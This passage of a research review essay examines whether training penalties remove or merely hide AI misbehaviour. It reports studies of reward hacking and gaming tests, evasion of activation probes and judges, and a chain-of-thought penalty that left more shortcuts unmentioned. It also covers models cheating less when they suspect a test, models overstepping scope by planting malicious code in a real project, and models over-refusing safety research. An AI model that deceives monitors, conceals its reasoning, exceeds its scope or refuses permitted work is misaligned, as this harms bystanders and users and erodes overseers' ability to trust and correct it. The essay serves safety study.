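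Screening puts less pressure on the model than a penalty does. Screening with the probe completely stopped evasion in which the model's internal activations change, but some runs still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening with the judge brought no benefit.

Training on easier problems reduced cheating even without a prohibition, which fits the incentive argument. Without a monitor, 60% of runs ended in cheating on the set where the model initially solved 49% of problems, compared with 100% on the set where it initially solved 20%. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on average on the easier set. Even among runs that cheated, models trained on the easier set later solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems. Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor changes, so the easier problems had not just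 delayed the cheating.

### Applying the lessons to other tasks

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two different environments. In the first, the model answered medical questions from patients, who ended each question by suggesting a diagnosis. Half of the suggestions were right. The model earned 1 point for matching a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient was wrong. Always agreeing with the patient therefore earns 0.75 points on average, and a model that ignores the suggestions has to match the physician about three times in four to do as well. The model learned to agree with the patient, although answering correctly would have earned more.

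In the second environment, the model wrote one-paragraph biographies of historical figures. Its score rose with the number of facts, the share of them that were true, and the general quality of the writing. The model learned to invent facts, because the extra detail raised its score more than the lost accuracy lowered it.

The improved designs flagged more answers, which led to more false alarms, and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used either a more capable judge or screening with the probe. The table shows how much each design reduced the rate of cheating compared with training without a monitor.

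| Environment | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | 22.4 points lower |
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points lower |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | 9 points lower |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | 86.2 points lower |

In the medical environment, both improved designs brought the rate down to that of a model trained without the loophole. The probe version reduced performance by 1.2 points, while the judge version didn't reduce it. With the biographies, the judge eliminated invented facts. The probe hardly helped, probably because it was trained on the wrong examples. It caught 68% of the inventions in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared when the model began to cheat. Easier tasks and screening made the probe's results slightly worse here, so the recipe doesn't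 work for every task.

These are good results for the judge, and the medical results look like more than avoidance, since the model agreed with the physician about as often as before. But the experiments used only one 4-billion-parameter model and loopholes that the researchers knew in advance and could label exactly. They also measured only how often the model cheated and how well it did the task, so a model that had merely suppressed its tendency to flatter patients could score the same.

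### Adding penalties as new habits appear

Developers of a commercial model usually can't list the loopholes in advance, but they can add prohibitions during training, as the Qwen team did by hand. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this for tasks in which no program can check the answer. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient and, separately, to write short stories. The main reward came from a model of people's preferences, which in the counselling task were those of clinical psychologists.

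Every five training steps, another language model, GLM 5.2, read 32 of the latest answers and looked for bad habits in those that the reward model had scored above average. It could add one habit to the list each time, after a check that the list didn't already cover it. A smaller model compared every new answer with the whole list, and each habit it found cost half a point:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

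Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $B_t$ is the list at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. A habit left the list once it no longer appeared in the sampled answers.

Without penalties, the reward model's score rose throughout the 200 steps of training, but scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With evolving penalties, the benchmark scores peaked higher and ended higher.

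| Training | Counselling, best (1–6) | Counselling, end | Stories, best (0–100) | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The reward model scored answers higher when they came from training without penalties, so a developer who relied on its scores would have released the worse model. The counselling replies averaged 1.00 without penalties and 0.92 with them.

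Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of joining the list of penalised habits and were then removed from it. The most common ones, such as asking several questions at once, became much rarer but persisted at a low rate until the end of training, so their penalties stayed and the list kept growing. They probably persisted because the reward model still rewarded them, so a habit raised a reply's total score whenever it gained more than the half-point penalty.

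Over the whole training run, GLM 5.2 found 20 habits in the counselling replies and 15 in the stories. At the end of training, the penalised model's counselling replies contained fewer than two of the 20 habits on average, compared with more than four in replies from the model trained without penalties.

### Was this rerouting or repair?

Parts of the list closely resemble Arbital's story of the programmers and their patches. At step 25, GLM 5.2 added a penalty for padding a simple exercise with scientific explanation that the patient hadn't asked for. Similar penalties followed for explaining the clinical reason for a tool (step 57), giving a short lecture about a symptom (step 102), explaining how a technique works (step 162), and doing so before proposing the technique (step 177). Each passed the check for duplicates.

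The habit of opening with "Okay" clearly shows how little the model generalised from one penalty to the next. When GLM 5.2 added the habit to the list of penalised behaviours at step 47, the list already included four penalties for different kinds of padding. Until then, the habit had spread just as it did in the model trained without penalties.

But the list can grow without one habit replacing another, and the comparison with the model trained without penalties suggests that this is what happened. That model showed more of the 20 habits, and the number per reply almost tripled during its training. So the late entries were probably habits that the reward model rewards with or without penalties, and that GLM 5.2 took time to learn.

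That comparison can't detect a substitute that isn't one of the 20 listed habits, such as a new flaw that the reward model scores highly. The outside benchmarks are therefore the more important evidence, because a harmful substitute should have lowered the scores on them.

About half of the overall gain in counselling came from one of the benchmark's five scales, which rates whether replies sound natural and free of formulaic phrases. The penalties target much the same thing, so a rise there was expected. The other four scales, which cover areas such as clinical accuracy and professional conduct, rose by 0.29 points on average. But much of the overall gain reflects a decline in the model trained without penalties, which the developers could have avoided by stopping training early. That model reached 3.69 before it declined, while the penalised model finished at 3.84.

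GLM 5.2 also scored the benchmark, which might have favoured a model trained to avoid the flaws GLM 5.2 detects. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models score the same conversations, and the gains were 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2's scoring. All the judges were language models, though, and the counselling comparison is based on one run with penalties and one without.

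The best evidence of rerouting came when Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of answers to its original 30,000 or so, each pairing a good reply with one that showed a listed habit, then started training again. Without penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. With penalties, GLM 5.2 found mostly different habits from those in the first run. The repair had dealt with many of the old habits, but the model learned others that the new reward model scored highly.

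Chance may explain some of that difference, since two runs with the same reward model might also have produced different lists. When Baldo and colleagues trained with the original reward model on conversations of up to four replies instead of single replies, the new list of 13 habits overlapped only partly with the first. Retraining the reward model barely changed its overall accuracy (78.48% before and 78.61% after), so many of its other biases presumably remained.

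On balance, the evolving penalties seem to fix the replies, as long as someone keeps looking for new habits. The reward model's preferences had not changed, so if the developers removed the penalties and continued training, the old habits would be rewarded again. Baldo and colleagues also point out that their method can't prevent a habit from starting, because it can only penalise one that has already appeared in several answers.

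### What replaces a harmful answer

A penalty rules out one kind of answer but doesn't specify what should replace it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that the replacement can be odd. The researchers started with two small models that answered harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which had never been trained to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed.

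At each training step, the model wrote answers to harmful and harmless requests while a probe scored its activations for harmfulness. Training then adjusted the model to lower the probe's score. A second term in the objective kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model. In one version the probe stayed fixed, and in another the researchers updated it after every step to match the changes in the model.

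The model quickly learned to avoid the fixed probe's penalty while still giving harmful answers. The penalty fell to zero, but the average harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the updated probe, harmfulness fell substantially.

One might expect the model to have started refusing. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful requests in the versions of the models that the researchers selected. Another language model sorted the answers, and most of what replaced harmful compliance fell into three groups:

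- In soft refusals, the model turned the request into something harmless without declining it. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.
- In empty compliance, the answer looked like what the user wanted but contained nothing usable, such as a program made of placeholders.
- In broken text, the model repeated a sentence or counted upwards until it ran out of space. This made up a large share of the answers, especially from Mistral.

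The damage was mostly confined to harmful requests. The researchers selected model versions that kept at least 95% of the original score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so the models could still write normally when the request was harmless.

These changes aren't rerouting, because the new answers, such as a recipe for fajitas, don't help anyone build a bomb. The prohibition achieved its main purpose, but answers that score low on harmfulness can still be ones that no developer would want to release. For example, when a user asked for a guide to manipulating someone into suicide, the model called this a wonderful topic, then described warning signs and ways to offer support.

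The same method worked much better for honesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes for deception and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and the answers stayed coherent and on topic. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model made up stories of whistleblowers and suppressed records, while the trained model objected that the animal was real.

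The difference may be because Qwen3-14B already had a good alternative. Asked plainly whether *T. rex* existed, it said yes even before this training, so it only had to give the same answer under pressure. The other two models did not already refuse, and their training included no examples of refusals. Here, Li and Shi's advice would be to pair a penalty with credit for the right action, and to demonstrate that action if the model never produces it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also used different models and trained on different layers.

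### A penalty on what the model wrote about its shortcuts

In the experiment on harmful requests, the penalty at least reached the behaviour the researchers wanted to stop. In a training run at Google, a penalty meant for shortcuts also affected the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Reading this reasoning is one of the main ways developers detect cheating, because models often describe a shortcut before they take it.

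According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the mistake occurred in a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming less inclined to take shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

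If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise in their typical features means it took 126 at the end, then these figures imply that it mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it took silently rose from about 11 to 46. On this rough estimate, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, and the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. Most of the 61% fall in hacking terms must then have come from the model saying less about each shortcut, or from using such terms less when it wasn't taking one.

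Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout training. The comparison is good evidence that penalising the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less. It is weaker evidence about how the penalty affected the model's use of shortcuts, because ordinary training on a reward with loopholes can also make shortcuts more common, as it did in every unmonitored run on Wong and colleagues' hardest problems.

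The penalty suppressed, as defined here, the model's talk about shortcuts but not the shortcuts themselves. It was meant to make the model describe its work honestly, or at least do the work honestly, but instead made the remaining dishonesty harder to see.

Hiding the reasoning from the reward may not protect it completely. Baldo and colleagues' reward model scored only the finished stories, yet the reasoning changed too. In training without penalties, the share of reasoning passages that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. A habit that training rewards in the answer can evidently spread to the reasoning before it. Silence about a shortcut did not spread this way in Google's comparison run, but that is evidence from only one run.

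### How often current models cheat

Developers have had time to respond to these problems, and some recent models cheat much less than others, but cheating was still a serious problem in July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

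By December, cheating rates differed greatly between models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), published in TechRadar, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic did well on a new test. The results come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched at the start of that month. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

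OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives some of the others:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
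| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could come from a single scenario. The 25 scenarios have equal weight, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%.

Gray Swan's test can't distinguish removal from concealment. It compares finished models, so it doesn't show how often each would have cheated without its developers' prohibitions, or even whether a prohibition explains the low rates. To look for removal, Gray Swan would have to train the models further and measure how quickly cheating returned. To look for concealment, it would have to vary whether a model has cues that it is being tested.

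*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in an environment built to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

The line may have led the model to hide a tendency, or it may have made clear what conduct people expected. Either way, Fable 5.2 still had the tendency, because it cheated in a third of attempts without the line. If a model cheats less when it believes it is in a test, then tests, including Gray Swan's, may understate how often it cheats in ordinary use. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

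The same post shows how much the measured cheating rate depends on the choice of tasks. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gave both models 4.1%. Most of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments. At first, peralice took those cases for errors by the automatic grader because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but on closer inspection the numbers in the code differed from those in its descriptions.

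## Does a prohibition hold in settings the training did not cover?

Developers can train a model on only some of the situations where it will be used, and they rely on a prohibition carrying over to the rest. Researchers call the difference between the training situations and those where the model is used distribution shift. In peralice's experiment, one line about a benchmark made Fable 5.2 cheat much less, although the task stayed the same.

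The shift from writing replies to taking actions matters much more now that people use models as agents. Refusal training has mostly taught models to refuse requests in writing, but an agent can send a payment or open a patient's file without writing anything objectionable.

### From words to actions

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a request in chat also refuse to carry it out when given tools. Their 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half are harmful. Each request appears in three versions. The first is an ordinary chat message. The second gives the model tools for that field, such as one that places a trade or one that changes a student's grade, and asks it to use them. The third adds the kind of pressure people use to talk a model out of refusing.

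Twenty rules, each a short program, checked whether a tool call was unsafe. They tested which tool the model called and what it entered, for example whether it asked for protected health data or left out a required approval. The rules flagged 1.4–3.4% of harmless tool runs, so false alarms could explain only a small part of the results.

The main measure is conditioned divergence, which is the share of the requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools:

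$$\text{conditioned divergence} = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat and unsafe with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat (75.3%). When the same requests came with tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe tool call on about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 52%.

The measure leaves out requests that the model answered in chat, so a model can't score badly just because it rarely refuses. But those requests are needed to judge how well a refusal in chat predicts what the model will do. Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on about 209 of the 384 requests (54.4%). About 59 of these calls came from the 95 requests it hadn't refused in chat, a rate of 62%. A developer could therefore learn very little from a refusal in chat about whether Qwen3-14B would act on the request. The last column of the table shows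 the same calculation for the other models.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat was a stronger sign of safe tool use for Llama and Gemma, whose rate of unsafe calls was about half as high on the requests they had refused. Size didn't explain the differences between models, since the largest did worse than two smaller ones. Command R's low figure is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the model used tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

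Pressure from the user raised the divergence in only two models, from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral. It made no difference in Llama and Command R, and slightly lowered the divergence in Gemma.

A model may make these calls because it doesn't recognise a request as harmful once it looks like routine office work, or because it doesn't apply a rule that it could state. Gupta and colleagues used some neutral system prompts and others that reminded the model about safety without mentioning the particular request. With the reminder, Gemma's divergence fell from 25% to 3%, and Llama's from 37% to 11%. These two models could evidently tell that many of the requests were harmful but didn't act on it without the reminder. Qwen's divergence was still 39% with the reminder, down from 63%, and Mistral's hardly changed.

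Gupta and colleagues acknowledge one substantial weakness in the comparison. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the other prompts name the tools to use, so the wording changes along with the setting. Some of the gap may come from telling the model to do something instead of asking about it. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of adding tools, though this makes little practical difference to a developer, because people do tell agents to do things.

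### Turning the refusal signal back up

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had found a refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that is associated with declining a request. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt activated this direction just before the model began its answer. In four of the five models, all except Llama, the activation was weaker when the model had tools.

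A weaker signal also predicted unsafe behaviour in all five models. In pairs of prompts where only one led to an unsafe call, the signal was weaker on that prompt 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

If the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. The researchers set the signal on each tool prompt to the value it had on the matching chat prompt, then counted how many unsafe calls disappeared.

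| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Model made a safe call instead | Model made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

Most of the prevented calls were not replaced by other calls, and 80–96% of the calls the models still made were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

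Pushing the signal beyond its chat value could similarly reduce harmless tool use along with unsafe calls. In Qwen, the strongest push that left the output coherent cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but tool use on harmless requests also fell from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, a push strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87–90% of the harmless ones. A gentler push in Mistral cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use.

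How much we can learn about refusal from this experiment depends on whether the researchers found the right direction. In Command R they probably did, since deleting the direction cut refusals in chat from 68% to 33%. In Qwen, deleting it raised refusals from 78% to 94%, and refusals also rose in Gemma. The direction therefore isn't simply what makes those two models refuse, so restoring it is a poor test of whether lost refusal explains their unsafe calls. Llama's result also needs caution, because the model made unsafe calls on 61% of the prompts in this experiment and only 29% in the main one.

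### Refusal training in text, tested on tools

Gupta and colleagues compared finished models, so they couldn't show what refusal training had contributed. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, did the training themselves, using seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models had a single tool, which fetched a web page. Each test request included a page's address and an instruction to use the page for one of 296 harmful purposes. In a matching harmless request, the model only had to summarise the page.

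The tool is read-only, so fetching a page does no damage in itself. But when models fetched the page for a harmful request, they went on to give a harmful answer 74.5% of the time, on average across the models.

The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with plain written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training examples contained no tool calls, and the harmful requests differed from those in the test. This text-only training clearly changed the actions of three models.

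| Model | Fetched the page for harmful requests before training | Fall after training | Remaining rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 19.6 points | About 51% |
| Hermes-3 (8B) | 84.5% | 54.8 points | About 30% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 61.5 points | About 28% |

These three models still fetched the page for 94.9–99.0% of harmless requests, so they had not just become reluctant to use the tool. This is better evidence about transfer than the gap in Gupta and colleagues' models, because here the researchers trained the models themselves and measured each one before and after. Training a model to refuse in writing can carry over to an action that the training never mentioned, although all three models still fetched pages for more than a quarter of harmful requests.

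The other four models gave no such clear result. Llama-3.2-3B fetched fewer pages for harmful requests but also for harmless ones, where its fetch rate fell from 100% to 80.7%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool for harmless requests altogether, and Qwen2.5-7B produced broken, repetitive output. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, used the same recipe for each, and call the experiment a pilot. A recipe tuned to each model might have done less damage.

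Fewer tool calls don't necessarily mean less harm. Before this training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer to 67.2% of them, mostly from information already stored in its weights. Counting only the harm done through the tool would have made it look like the safest of the seven models, although only two were more harmful overall.

Nawal and colleagues also found a direct case of a model not applying a rule it could state. In 33.6% of the harmful tool calls, the model wrote a refusal in the same turn, so a user reading the reply would have seen only the refusal.

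### Looking at pictures before answering

Giving a model tools can make it less likely to refuse, even when the forbidden act is still just writing an answer. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that can read images. In a typical request, a user shows a photograph of someone picking a pocket and asks how to do it. In some tests the models answered directly, and in others they could first use harmless tools to zoom in on the image, label its contents, read its text or run code on it.

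Takehi and colleagues found that all 11 models refused less often when they had tools, on each of three sets of harmful requests. The failure rate, the share of requests a model did not refuse, rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It went from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo. These rises are much smaller than the divergences in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, but the measures differ because Takehi and colleagues report the net change in the failure rate, while conditioned divergence is the share of refusals that turned into unsafe acts.

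Neither what the zoom tool revealed nor the length of the prompt explained the rise in failures. The failure rate stayed at about 34% when the zoom tool was replaced with a fake one that returned the original image. In the five proprietary models, a much shorter prompt gave nearly the same rise as the full one (3.8 points compared with 4.2). The effect was larger in Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial system with its own built-in tools, which failed to refuse 33.1% of the requests in its ordinary mode and 48.2% in its agentic vision mode.

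Takehi and colleagues suggest that the original request has less influence on the model as tool results accumulate. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common with each additional tool call. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because the model chose how many calls to make, and a model that is about to refuse has little need to zoom in on the image first. A second test is more convincing. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer added no new information, as with the safety reminders, but it reduced failures by 7.6% on average and helped every model.

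They also suggest that describing what the tools found takes attention away from safety. With tools, 52.3% of successful refusals began by describing the image, compared with about 19% without tools. But all of these answers were refusals, so starting with a description evidently doesn't prevent one.

A change of language can have a similar effect. Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in 2023 that GPT-4 refused harmful requests far less often in languages with little training text, such as Zulu, than in English. This looks more like a failure to recognise the request, since a model may miss what the user wants in a language it understands poorly. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the gap may be quite different in current models. Nawal and colleagues tested only English requests, so the transfer they found from words to tools might not hold in other languages.

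### When the model thinks about who is checking

Developers usually test whether a prohibition works, but a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) studies a broader habit called "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how the model is scored or overseen when the scenario itself hasn't mentioned scoring or oversight. A model can metagame without believing it is in a test. For example, it might follow an instruction during ordinary use because it thinks a monitor would catch a violation.

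Researchers tested o3, a 2025 reasoning model, at several points during the reinforcement learning that made it more capable, before its safety training. In alignment tests, the share of runs where it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of the training tasks were alignment tests, so the model probably learned this habit because thinking about the grader generally helps to earn reward.

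OpenAI then compared this version with the o3 that it released, which had also gone through alignment training. The results depended heavily on the scenario:

- In one scenario, an agent under strong pressure to reach a goal had recorded values above a permitted limit and could falsify its log. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%.
- In another, the model learned that doing too well on a set of questions would stop its deployment. Misaligned actions *rose* from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%.
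- When o3 had to report on a coding task that was impossible to complete, metagaming barely changed (62.1% before and 58.3% after).

A developer who had tested only the first scenario would have thought the training worked very well. Even in that scenario, metagaming may have fallen because o3 stopped thinking about the grader or because it stopped writing those thoughts down, and OpenAI couldn't yet tell which. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the alignment training may not have caused the rise in the second scenario.

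Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. After manual checks, OpenAI found it in about 0.01% of sampled coding conversations by its own staff and about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. But developers use tests to measure whether a prohibition holds. If a model behaves well in tests because it expects someone to check, its good results will carry over only to settings where it still expects a check.

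### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

A model can also behave worse because it thinks a situation isn't real. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

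In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it sincerely believed this, it might have had a sound rule against attacking bystanders but failed to recognise that it applied. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools.

On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

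With about four additions to its summary, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation, since the model could reach the right judgement from its summary but didn't act on that judgement while working.

The researchers next added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 runs, down from all 25 before. That is alarming after such a plain instruction, but Mythos 5 mostly obeyed the specific ban. In the earlier runs, it had failed to get from "this would harm a real person" to "so I shouldn't do it", a step that a general prohibition depends on.

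Other models had the same problem to a lesser extent. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

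Part of the explanation is that the models often didn't consider whether their actions would cause harm. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Models consider the harm when a researcher asks about it directly, but nothing prompts them to do so in the middle of a long task.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models gave when asked. Mythos 5's most common one, in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was fake. Every invalid argument the researchers observed favoured the conclusion that would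 let the model finish its task, which was that the maintainer was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured models whose beliefs lean towards whatever lets them complete a task. Baum's analysis of incentives predicts much the same effect. Weak reasoning ability is an unlikely cause, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company. But the researchers didn't have the details of Anthropic's training, and they describe their evidence about its role as fairly indirect. They also had no version of Mythos 5 without its safety training, so they couldn't use the replays to measure how much that training had reduced such attacks.

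### A low rate for the wrong reason

To test whether the incident was a one-off, the same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
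| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, apparently for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, as did that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in the runs where they stopped. A model that stops because it can't get an account isn't following a prohibition, and its rate could rise if it became more capable or the task became easier.

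Some of the large fall from Mythos 5 to the later Anthropic models may well reflect better alignment. But the later models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell how much of the fall comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is even harder to interpret because it stated, correctly, in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked only because it knew nobody would get hurt. However, its instructions put the targets off limits whether or not they were real, and Mythos 5 had made a similar claim of fabrication about people who did exist. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

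### When the prohibition spreads to harmless requests

A prohibition can also make a model refuse harmless requests in a new setting, though this is now rare for ordinary requests. Gupta and colleagues' five models refused at most 1% of harmless chat requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Before any extra training, Nawal and colleagues' models fetched the page for 95–100% of requests to summarise pages about harmful subjects. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 93–99%.

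Nawal and colleagues also tested borderline requests, which kept the harmful subject and the page but gave the user a protective or educational purpose, such as checking facts. Six of the seven models fetched the page at least 99.7% of the time. Mistral-7B did so only 33.4% of the time, but it tended not to use the tool in most conditions.

These six models evidently respond to the action a user requests as well as to the subject. In a separate experiment on 147 of the harmful requests, the researchers replaced one part of each request at a time with neutral words. Replacing the action changed the rate of fetching by 19 points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the subject. This is roughly what a developer would want, because a model that responded mainly to the subject would refuse to help a chemistry teacher explain why a substance is dangerous.

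Models over-refuse much more often when a request closely resembles a forbidden one, as the two small models in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* did. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, also frequently refused to help with safety research. Such research often involves the same material as the behaviour it is meant to prevent, so a model that has learned the rule well can still mistake a permitted request for a forbidden one.

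Reminding a model of its rule does not reduce this kind of mistake and may make it worse. More refusal training can also make it worse, as results from four of the seven models in Nawal and colleagues' study suggest. Granite-3.1-8B fetched the page for every harmless request before it was trained on the 80 written refusals, and for none afterwards. If the researchers had tested it only on harmful requests, they could easily have concluded that it had learned when not to use its tool, when in fact it had stopped using it.

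## What changes inside a model that has learned not to do something?

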